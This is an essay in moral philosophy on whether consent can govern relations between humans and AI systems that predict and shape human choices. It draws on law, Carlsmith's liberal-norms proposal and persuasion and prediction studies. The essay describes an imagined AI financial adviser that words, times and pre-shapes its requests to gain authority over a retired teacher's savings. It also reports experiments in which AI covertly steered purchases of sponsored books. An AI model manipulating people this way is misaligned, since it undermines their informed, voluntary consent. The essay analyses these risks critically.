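# Consent as a minimal rule between humans and AI systems that can predict and shape their choices

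## What would a rule of consent between humans and AI systems require?

Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Without a patient's permission, a surgeon's cut would be an assault rather than an operation. Medicine, sexual ethics, property law and political philosophy all use the idea. In liberal societies, in the philosophical rather than the party sense, consent also helps people live side by side when they disagree about religion, money and what a good life looks like. Each person has something of their own, such as a body, a house or a private life, that others may enter only with permission.

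Some writers on artificial intelligence think a similar arrangement could extend to AI systems whose aims differ from ours. A human who asks a neighbour for permission usually has only a rough idea of the answer, but an AI system might know it in advance, and might also know how to ask in order to get a different one. Consent can be valid despite a good deal of inequality between the parties, as when patients know far less medicine than their surgeons. It is much less obvious that consent is still valid when one party can predict the other's answer and change it by asking differently.

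### What consent does

*Consent and Normativity*, a paper in moral philosophy, observes that philosophers and ordinary people almost universally accept that A's valid consent permits B to do something that B was not permitted to do before. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd found this magical because a person can remove a long-standing barrier to other people's conduct with a nod. In her 2005 book review, *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, she wrote that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties and batteries into football games.

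A person always consents to something in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the schema as A consenting to B's doing something to A under a certain description. The description matters a great deal, as the case of Mary Schloendorff shows. She entered a New York hospital in 1908 with a stomach complaint, and her doctors found a lump that they said they could not identify without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but told the house physician that there must be no operation, and repeated this to the night nurse and to the doctor who gave her the gas. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene and lost several fingers.

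In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the Court of Appeals of New York wrote that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault. Schloendorff said she had agreed only to an examination. The doctors denied this, but the appeal judges had to take her account as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict against her. She still lost, because the court held that the surgeons were not the hospital's servants and the hospital was therefore not liable for them. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) notes that scholars have questioned whether the case deserves its fame as an emblem of patient self-determination. It is still a clear example of the limits of consent, because Schloendorff's agreement to an examination gave nobody permission to do anything else.

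According to the LSU Law Center, the law historically required a doctor only to tell the patient what he was going to do and get her agreement. Since the 1970s, writers on medical ethics have asked for more, and consent that succeeds in giving permission is now usually called "valid" consent. It has three standard conditions. Competence is the mental ability to make the decision at hand; a delirious patient lacks it for most decisions. Information means that the person has learned, and can grasp, what matters to the decision. Voluntariness means that the choice is free of coercion and other controlling influence. The standard case of coercion is a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, but Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, adds that undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage can also defeat voluntariness. He also notes that some agreements fail because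 of their content, however freely a person enters them. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce a contract to become a slave.

Philosophers still debate how informed, free and competent a person must be to give valid consent (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sliding scale, on which the demands rise with the risk and importance of the decision, and also when the person asking has a conflict of interest and works without supervision. A nurse drawing blood therefore owes the patient very little explanation, but the demands would be high for an AI system that had a stake in the answer and worked unsupervised.

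An agreement that fails the conditions for consent can look exactly like one that meets them. Hurd discusses a 1992 Texas case in which a man with a knife broke into a woman's apartment and demanded sex. Afraid for her life and of AIDS, she agreed on condition that he wore a condom. A grand jury refused to indict him for rape, and one participant later explained that several jurors had treated the bargain as consent. Peter Westen, the legal scholar whose book Hurd was reviewing, says the jurors confused "factual consent", a choice to submit given the alternatives, with the "legal consent" that would have justified the man's conduct. Hurd objects to calling the woman's choice consent of any kind, because it gave her attacker no right to do anything. Despite this disagreement over the word, both hold that he had no permission and that the jurors were wrong to consider only whether she had agreed.

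In Hurd's other useful case, from the 1890s, a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants who were receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realising that the doctor was about to inject her. He had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. Hurd thinks that he wronged her but has a full excuse. The excuse depends on what he could not reasonably have known, so it would not apply to an AI system that can model what the other party has misunderstood.

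### Sharing a society without sharing values

*Being nicer than Clippy*, a January 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the fullest statement of the proposal to extend liberal norms to AI. "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a standard example. Its only goal is to make paperclips, and once it is powerful enough, it takes the world apart for materials. People commonly conclude from this example that an AI with the wrong values would be a catastrophe, so everything depends on giving it the right ones.

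Carlsmith thinks this conflates two fears. One is that AI systems will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AI systems will steer the future by their own values, and that the result will be worth almost nothing by ours. Under liberal ethics, killing and theft violate boundaries, and people may defend themselves with means they could not use in other contexts. Liberal ethics offers much less guidance about an agent that merely wants strange things and pursues them lawfully, and what it offers leans towards leaving the agent alone.

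A rule of consent would depend mostly on boundaries that divide the world into regions belonging to different people. Literal property is the plainest example, and bodily autonomy is another. Some of our preferences concern whether these boundaries function, for instance whether deals are consensual and whether anyone is stealing. Others concern what people do inside their own regions, and Carlsmith calls these "meddling preferences". A neighbour who plays noise music or collects stamps may be wasting his evenings, but that is his own business. A strict utilitarian has trouble saying this, since he wants to maximise welfare everywhere, including in the neighbour's back yard. Clippy, an imagined AI that wants to maximise paperclips, has the same trouble. Carlsmith imagines a human waking up in a peaceful civilization that spends all its resources on paperclips and contains no suffering. He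 finds it very plausible that the human should mostly leave it alone, however much the human prefers fun to paperclips.

Carlsmith doesn't think that boundaries protect everything inside them. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and genocide inside a country can justify crossing its borders. He observes that intervention in such cases often serves to stop another boundary violation. But he admits that the details are hard, including when a thing becomes someone's, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and how taxation fits in. In the comments on his essay, a reader called tailcalled argued that parents tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, and that it is hard to distinguish these impositions from abuse by boundaries alone; in practice we distinguish them by harm. The same reader worried that if an AI enforced boundaries, people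 would learn to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary violation.

Any rule of consent has this problem. A person's permission matters only if they had the standing to refuse, so the parties must first agree on what belongs to whom. Technology can also change what belongs to whom. *The technology of liberalism*, an essay that builds on Carlsmith's, gives the example of private computing power. Letting people do as they like with their own machines seems harmless until the machines can run minds that are capable of suffering.

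Despite these difficulties, a consent norm has the advantage of being minimal, meaning that parties can keep it without sharing values. To stay off a neighbour's land, I need to know where the boundary is and whether she has given permission, but I don't need an opinion about her crops. By contrast, two parties can both follow a norm of making the world as happy as possible only if they agree on what happiness is and how much it matters. An agent that wants to make paperclips would have to give up that aim to follow the happiness norm, but could keep it under a consent norm as long as it respected others' boundaries. Consent therefore looks like a candidate for relations between humans and AI systems, where nobody can count on shared aims. Carlsmith favours tolerance towards AI systems as well as from them, though whether a much weaker mind can give consent that counts is a separate dispute.

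A minimal rule is not necessarily neutral or easy to keep. He acknowledges that drawing its lines probably takes specific human values. Its three conditions also require some of the understanding of other people that the rule seemed to leave out. To inform someone properly, I have to know what matters to her, even if it doesn't matter to me, and to avoid controlling her, I have to know what would control her. An AI system that models people well is in an excellent position to meet these demands, but the same knowledge would let it get around them.

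### The people who like paperclips

To test the idea, Carlsmith imagines a human sect instead of AIs. The sect arose some time in the 1960s, and its members are law-abiding, kind and cooperative, but they want to spend nearly everything they have on paperclips. They fill their yards and garages with neatly stacked boxes of paperclips, and richer members own warehouses. A liberal would have no grounds to object to anything described so far.

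He then imagines that the paperclip people succeed. They are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and their work makes the whole society richer and healthier. Their numbers and share of capital grow, and they gain influence over politics and public opinion more honestly and openly than many rival groups do. Analysts project that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. He also supposes that we somehow know they will keep respecting the norms once they are dominant. Everyone else keeps a secure and very ample space of their own, and most of the future's resources become paperclips.

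Carlsmith calls that outcome a catastrophic waste of potential, but he insists that it differs in kind from murder and theft. He compares it to losing a race with another country to settle empty territory. If we resist the paperclip people, we are competing with them for unclaimed resources, so we lack the justifications for violence that we would have against an invader.

At the end, under the heading "Is niceness enough?", he doubts that minimal norms are sufficient. A society could respect property, obey its laws and pass those laws democratically, and still reach a future without love, joy, beauty or even consciousness. One of his examples is a broadly libertarian world in which every sentient being eventually dies, loses its property or gets outcompeted, through processes that break no rule. To prevent this, he thinks, agents who care about things like love and consciousness must hold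 enough power to preserve them. *The technology of liberalism* adds that free competition may let some parties grow until they can violate everyone else's boundaries, which would destroy the arrangement that let them grow. On a more everyday scale, Rees and Ichikawa, in *The limits of consent*, argue that many wrongs involving unequal power occur even where there is consent. So a defender of the consent rule should claim only that it forbids certain ways of treating people, not that it guarantees a good future.

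That doubt is about what follows if everybody keeps the rule. A prior question is whether the paperclip people did keep it. The story assumes in a parenthesis that "all the economic transactions they engage in are consensual, fully-informed, and mutually beneficial". Carlsmith can fairly assume this, because he wants to isolate the ethics of being outcompeted and warns that he is not predicting that misaligned AI systems will behave like the sect. But it is a large assumption.

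When a member of the sect buys an orchard from a widow, "consensual" means that he did not threaten her or wear her down. "Fully-informed" means that if he had heard about a railway coming through, so had she. "Mutually beneficial" means that she ended up better off. The story also takes her competence for granted, because everyone in it is an ordinary adult. Suppose instead that none of this is guaranteed and the buyer has a talent for reading people. He knows that she would refuse in June but accept in the week of her husband's anniversary, so he calls that week. She still says yes, the deed at the land registry is the same, and the price may be too. After a few hundred thousand such sales, the sect would be just as dominant, but we could no longer say with confidence that it had got there without crossing anyone's boundaries. Which of the two fears the story illustrates therefore depends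 on whether these conditions are stipulated. In dealings with real AI systems they can't be, so somebody would have to find out whether they hold.

Influence over public opinion raises the same difficulty for the rules on which consent depends. Voters and legislators settle much of what counts as property, fraud or undue pressure. If one group can shift their views at will, it can change those definitions through elections in which everybody votes freely by the usual tests.

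Even with every assurance in place, each seller agreed only to a sale, and none agreed, or was asked, to let the sect end up with most of the world. If consent covers an act only under the description the person accepted, as Schloendorff complained, then valid consent to many separate deals is not consent to their combined effect. Liberals usually accept this gap in markets, but it is harder to accept when the buyer could foresee the combined effect from the start and the sellers could not.

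### Predicting a choice and changing it

The buyer of the orchard used two powers at once, and they are worth separating, because they make trouble for consent in different ways.

A waiter who has served the same customer for ten years may know that he will order the soup, but the order is still the customer's own choice. Prediction does threaten the point of asking, because a system that is nearly certain of the answer seems to have little reason to wait for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients may one day refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms or language models predict they would be glad to have had. It also describes the older practice of "presumed consent", in which doctors treat an unconscious patient on the ground that she would have agreed. Critics call this a fiction if it means that she did agree. It is more defensible as a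 claim about what she would have said, but that is hypothetical consent, and she has still not given anyone permission.

Influencing people means changing what they choose, which doesn't require predicting what any individual will do. A company that puts up a poster in a railway station changes some people's purchases without knowing whose. Influence raises the question of whether a person's consent is still their own. If a doctor puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, the whole sounds better than it is, and ethicists have not settled how far such mild manipulation undermines the patient's consent. Influence can also change the preferences behind a choice. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) observes that we tend to treat consent as less than fully effective when it rests on preferences formed in certain ways, but argues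 that some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support effective consent.

The powers to predict and to shape a person's choices are most troublesome when one party has both. Let *W* be the set of truthful ways to word a request, and let *r(w)* be the answer the other person would give to wording *w*. If *r(w)* is the same for every *w* in *W*, an asker who knows *r* can foresee the answer but cannot change it by rewording the request. If *r(w)* is yes for some wordings and no for others, an asker who knows *r* chooses the answer by choosing the wording. Salespeople have always done a rough version of this, but they work from hunches and are often wrong.

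Neutral wording does not solve the problem by itself, because somebody still has to choose the order and timing of the question. When a clerk reads it from a printed form, any effect of the phrasing on the answer is accidental. The effect can't be accidental when the asker is a system that knows *r*, because the system knows what answer will follow from whichever wording it uses. Even a system that wants only what is best for the person still has to decide which answer she will give.

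Suppose a retired teacher keeps her savings with a firm whose AI adviser recommends trades, and she approves each one herself. The adviser now asks for standing authority to move her money without checking with her each time. It has two years of her messages and can predict her answer to each way of asking. If it begins with the fees and the risk of loss, she will refuse. She will agree if it begins with the evenings she spent last month approving small trades, or if it asks in the week after a market fall that faster action would have let her avoid. All three requests contain the same true statements and offer the same terms, and differ only in order or timing.

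The boundary in this case is very clear, because the money is hers and moving it without her permission would wrong her. The norm is also minimal, since the adviser could respect it without caring about the nephew she hopes to leave the money to. The conditions for consent appear to hold as well. She is competent, she has every relevant fact, and nobody has threatened her or lied to her. A compliance officer who read the record of the conversation would find nothing wrong with it.

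Small changes to the case separate the power to predict her choice from the power to shape it. If she would say yes to every version of the request, the adviser can still predict her answer, but its wording doesn't affect her decision. If she would refuse every version today, the adviser could spend the spring sending her well-chosen articles about people who fret over their investments, until she wanted someone else to manage hers. It could then ask in the plainest words, stating the fees first, and she would agree.

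The standing authority the teacher would be signing resembles the carte blanche that medical patients sometimes want to give their doctors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of it and prefer that patients decide as they go along, but a waiver that the patient can withdraw at any time is easier to accept. The teacher could have the same right to withdraw, though the adviser could presumably predict whether she would ever use it.

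## How well can AI systems predict and change what people choose?

Researchers have measured how well real AI systems can predict and influence people's choices, as the retired teacher's imaginary adviser does, but they have almost always measured the two abilities separately. AI systems now beat expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. They are much weaker at predicting what a particular person will choose, and in some tests their predictions are barely more accurate than a guess based on the person's age, income and politics.

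### Contests with human persuaders

Until recently it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the existing comparisons and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference, though results varied widely between studies. Some results favoured AI, but they came from comparisons with ordinary online workers, who have no particular talent for persuasion.

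Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Most of the team came from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, meaning they filed their plans before collecting any data.

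In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted by text for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A computer program randomly assigned them to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o on a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

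A representative sample of 132 British laypeople moved participants 4.7 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved participants 8.2 points further than the laypeople did. Because some people might be far better at this than others, the researchers also held a knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. AI moved participants 5.6 points further than this group did. It also moved participants 4.6 points further (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) than 56 elite competitive debaters did. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

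Some people might have been as persuasive as AI even if the average person wasn't, so the team estimated a separate effect for each human persuader. The best human's effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

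Forty-three debaters came back for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which may be due to chance. They were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI systems in the same experiment.

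### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI systems outperformed the debaters because they produced more text. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas an AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the team held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, those systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

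The proposed explanation for differences in persuasiveness is the number of checkable factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across thirteen groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers no longer found a reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

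I find the evidence about speed and length more convincing than the evidence about claims.

The researchers randomly assigned the limit on speed and length, so the limit very probably caused the drop. But they did not vary the number of claims independently, so other effects of the limit may have contributed. A shorter, slower message also gives the reader more time to think of objections, and participants found the restricted AI less enjoyable and less understanding, though those ratings fell only about half as far as their ratings of its arguments. The chat platform blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but it also slowed the human persuaders, and speed turned out to matter, so a campaigner with prepared paragraphs might do better.

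The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, as strongly as accurate claims were.

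This complicates a rule of consent. The usual remedy for unequal knowledge is to tell the weaker party more, but here doing so gives the stronger party more influence. These experiments don't settle whether persuading someone with a large number of true claims would count as manipulation.

### From opinions to actions

Giving consent is an action, and a change in someone's stated opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on charity appeals,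 where changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently alter their donations. The debaters' defeat therefore does not by itself show who would be better at getting people to sign a petition.

The last of the four contests with humans therefore measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. In a separate contest over policy opinions, AI had beaten canvassers from the firm by 5.9 points. This time the AI was instructed to explain concretely what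 a donation would achieve, because the petition research had found dense information less effective at getting people to act. The number of checkable claims may therefore explain much less about donations than it does about opinions.

In all these conversations, participants could see that their partner was arguing for something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested influence that was harder to see. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational AI system. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the products to be "sponsored", without telling participants. People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, hardly more than the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. When the AI system promoted the sponsored books,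 people chose one 61.2% of the time. Most participants noticed no steering, and an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the steering. When the AI was told to conceal its intent, participants' detection accuracy fell below 10%.

Of these experiments, the bookshop one comes closest to the teacher's situation, because people made a choice that felt like their own and didn't know that anything had influenced it. But very little was at stake. Many people don't much mind which book they get, so they are easy to steer.

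The effects on opinion mostly wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 of them rated the policy positions again, five to ten months after the original conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave.

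That is reassuring about opinions but less so about consent, because a signature remains valid after the mood in which somebody gave it has passed. If the teacher signs over authority in March and returns to her old views by Christmas, the adviser can still move her money unless she remembers to withdraw her permission.

The results also may not generalize beyond this setting. Participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently. Someone the listener already trusts, such as a friend or family doctor, might also do better against AI than a debater the listener has never met.

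### Does it help to know the person?

The AI systems in the policy contests had instructions to persuade by giving information about the issue. The teacher's adviser relies instead on what it knows about her, and evidence is mixed on whether such knowledge makes AI more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* cites work in which GPT-4 outperformed human opponents in debates when it had demographic information about the other person, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

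*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the recipient by a language model raised more money than generic appeals in only one of its two experiments. Appeals tailored to a different sort of person from the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. A generic appeal may therefore work better when the asker's information about the recipient is inaccurate.

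### Forecasting the next choice

The best-known general model of human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Many of these experiments were laboratory tasks, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data, then had the model predict each of those people's choices from all their earlier ones.

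They scored the predictions by average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ

Here *T* is the number of choices, and *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked. A lower score is better, and an even guess between two options scores about 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the options people picked was about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the specialised models. This is a clear improvement over decades of specialised work, but it leaves a lot of doubt about any single choice.

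*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can score well at predicting people's next choices just by assuming they will repeat their last one. Suppose someone keeps choosing between two slot machines, and halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts the same choice as last time will be right on most rounds but wrong on the round when the person switches. When the researchers let Centaur play such a game alone, feeding its own choices back into it, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. On a card-sorting test from outside Centaur's training data, in which people must work out a hidden rule, a specialised model beat it even at predicting the next choice.

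The two teams disagree about how well Centaur does on its own. Binz and colleagues ran it alone on a gambling task and reported that it earned about as much as people do and explored its options to a similar degree. On the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left.

Centaur predicts best when it has a person's history and needs to predict only their next step, and an AI adviser with two years of someone's messages would be in that position. But assuming that the person will do the same as last time is a poor way to predict whether they will grant standing authority over their savings, because that decision may depart from what they have always done.

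Liu and Ding (2025) raise a different objection in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They conclude that Centaur relies heavily on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and does not truly understand the task. On four tasks where Centaur had done especially well, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to give the same answer. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, and on two of them it did so even when given only the string of past choices. Its predictions were better with the full text, so it was using some of the context. The finding counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but much less against Centaur as a forecaster, because an asker can benefit from a crude regularity for as long as it holds.

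### Simulating one person

Laboratory gambling is some way from decisions about savings or surgery. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, began with people's accounts of their own lives. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave this material to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study, and told it to answer new questions as that person would. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, predictions matched people's real answers as follows:

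| Basis of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given both, and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person's answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer when asked again, so 79.5% is a fairer ceiling for the model's accuracy than 100%. With both the interview and the surveys, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and that ceiling. It still matched 67.1% of answers when four fifths of the interview transcript was removed at random.

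The advantage disappeared when participants made choices for real money. In five economic games, such as sharing a sum with a stranger, the simulations based on interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The simulated people also behaved more like rational earners than the real people did, and adding richer information about the real people didn't correct this. People asked for consent usually face a decision with consequences, so the games are a better guide than the survey to how well AI systems can predict their answers.

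Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made a "digital twin" of each real person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 0.833.

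On average the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for a model with no information about the person. A model with only fourteen demographic facts scored 0.746, not significantly worse than the full twin. The researchers also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The correlation was about 0.20, better than the 0.145 from demographic facts but still weak. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reported a similar result for personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the model had stayed close to how people in general answer.

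These results are more consistent than they first appear. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks and also found that simulations based on demographic facts resemble a generic respondent more than the actual person. With the interview and surveys added, the simulations matched the person 73% of the time and the generic respondent 64%. The studies may differ because of the questions they asked. Park's team removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but in about half of the remaining cases the interviews still gave the model the answer or a basis for inferring it. Peng's team asked about unfamiliar matters, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. Language models seem fairly good at inferring a person's other views from what they have been told about that person, and much worse at predicting how the person will react to something new.

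### From forecasts to chosen answers

The adviser needs to predict how the same woman would answer each version of the request, which is the function *r(w)* in the earlier notation. None of these studies measured that for individuals. The nearest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who repeated five published experiments with both real people and simulations of them to see whether a change in the situation would affect both in the same way. The simulations built from interviews and surveys put the five effects in nearly the right order of size (a correlation of 0.92, though from only five cases), but exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. A system that relied on such simulations would have a rough idea of which changes matter most, but would greatly overestimate how much it could change the answer.

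No system in the persuasion experiments could reliably get people to choose what it promoted. About half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position still did not support it afterwards, and nearly four in ten book buyers chose something the AI was not promoting. But the experiments do give a minimum for how many answers depended on the asker. If conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, then, sampling error aside, at least about one person in five signed who would not have signed otherwise. Neither the average nor the signatures show which people these were.

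Claims about years of contact with a trusted adviser, or about decisions as large as what to do with a retired teacher's savings, are still extrapolations. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that otherwise fades, but people may also think harder about their savings than about a £1 bonus. A direct test of prediction and influence together would not be hard to design. A system would forecast each participant's answer to several truthful wordings of a request. Half the participants would then receive the wording the system chose for them, and the other half would receive one at random. The difference in acceptance rates would show how much choosing the wording for each person increases acceptance.

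## What does a yes show when the asker can predict it?

In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), the AI-safety researcher Ramana Kumar describes a babysitter who knows from experience how a child's surroundings will affect what he notices, how he feels and what he says he wants. If she leaves the paints on the table, for example, he will ask to paint. If she puts them away and opens the garden door, he will ask to go outside. She can sincerely promise to do whatever he chooses, but his choice depends on what she did with the paints. Kumar argues that a party with enough control over someone can manipulate any sign of that person's wishes, even without meaning to.

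Many powerful parties care more about their own goals than about the people under them. Kumar's examples include advertising and colonisation, but he thinks a hard problem remains even when the powerful party acts out of love or moral conviction. The babysitter can't solve it by being kind, since she still has to put the paints somewhere. She can't solve it by getting to know the child better either, because Kumar counts the ability to predict someone as a form of power over them, alongside physical strength and support from others.

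A person may be able to manipulate an answer without doing so. Even if the babysitter did steer the child, it isn't obvious what the child lost, since he likes both painting and the garden. If his tastes stay the same throughout (changing a person's wishes raises further difficulties), what he lost depends on what his answer was good for.

### Consent as a check

Requiring consent gives people authority over what is theirs, and it can also screen out bad proposals. The retired teacher knows things about her plans that her adviser may not. If she is more likely to agree to a proposal when it is good for her than when it is bad, requiring her agreement stops a larger share of the bad proposals than of the good ones. A good proposal here is one she would be glad of, judged by the wishes she already has, if she could see all its effects.

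Let *a* be the probability that she says yes to a good proposal and *b* the probability that she says yes to a bad one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

odds that the proposal is good, after a yes = (*a*/*b*) × odds that it was good beforehand

Suppose three in ten proposals are good, and she accepts 30% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The ratio *a*/*b* is 6, so her yes raises the odds that a proposal is good from 3:7 to 18:7, and 72% of the proposals she accepts are good. If the ratio were 1, her yes would not change the odds.

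A competent adult may agree to something that is bad for her, and her permission is still real if she regrets it. The ratio therefore measures only one of the things that consent does. But one of the usual reasons for leaving decisions to the people they affect is that those people are good judges of their own interests, and that reason weakens as the ratio falls towards 1.

### A rational listener who gains nothing

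Even when no one lies or makes a mistake, consent can lose its value to the person who gives it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a persuader can gain anything from a listener who is perfectly rational and knows the persuader's aim. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty.

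The same numbers apply to the teacher. Her adviser will bring her 100 proposals and wants her to accept every one. Both of them know that 30 are good, but she can't tell which. Accepting a good proposal is worth +1 to her, accepting a bad one −1, and refusing 0, so she agrees whenever the chance that a proposal is good is at least half.

If it tells her nothing, she refuses everything, because 30% is less than a half. If it tells her which proposals are good, she accepts those 30. It gets more agreement by committing in advance to recommend every good proposal and three sevenths of the bad ones. It then recommends 60 proposals, of which 30 are good and 30 are bad. She knows the rule, works out that a recommended proposal has exactly an even chance of being good, and accepts. If *q* is the share of bad proposals that the adviser recommends, the largest share she will tolerate is the solution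 of

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*) = 0.5

which is 3/7.

So she says yes 60 times and is wrong in 30 of them. Her gains and losses cancel out, so she is no better off than if she had refused everything. An adviser that told her which proposals were good would have earned her 30. In the courtroom version, the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

Her yes carries some information, since the ratio is 7/3. The adviser has told her just enough to get her to agree. Anything she could learn for herself after hearing the recommendation, perhaps from a rival adviser, would help her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out about the judge. She would also do better if she could commit in advance to refusing anything she wasn't certain about. The adviser would then have to tell her everything, because it gets nothing from a refusal.

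The example assumes that the adviser cannot hide or distort what it finds, and that she knows how it makes its recommendations. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the more everyday example of a school whose grading policy is public, so employers know what a grade is worth. Clients of an AI adviser rarely know anything comparable about its recommendations.

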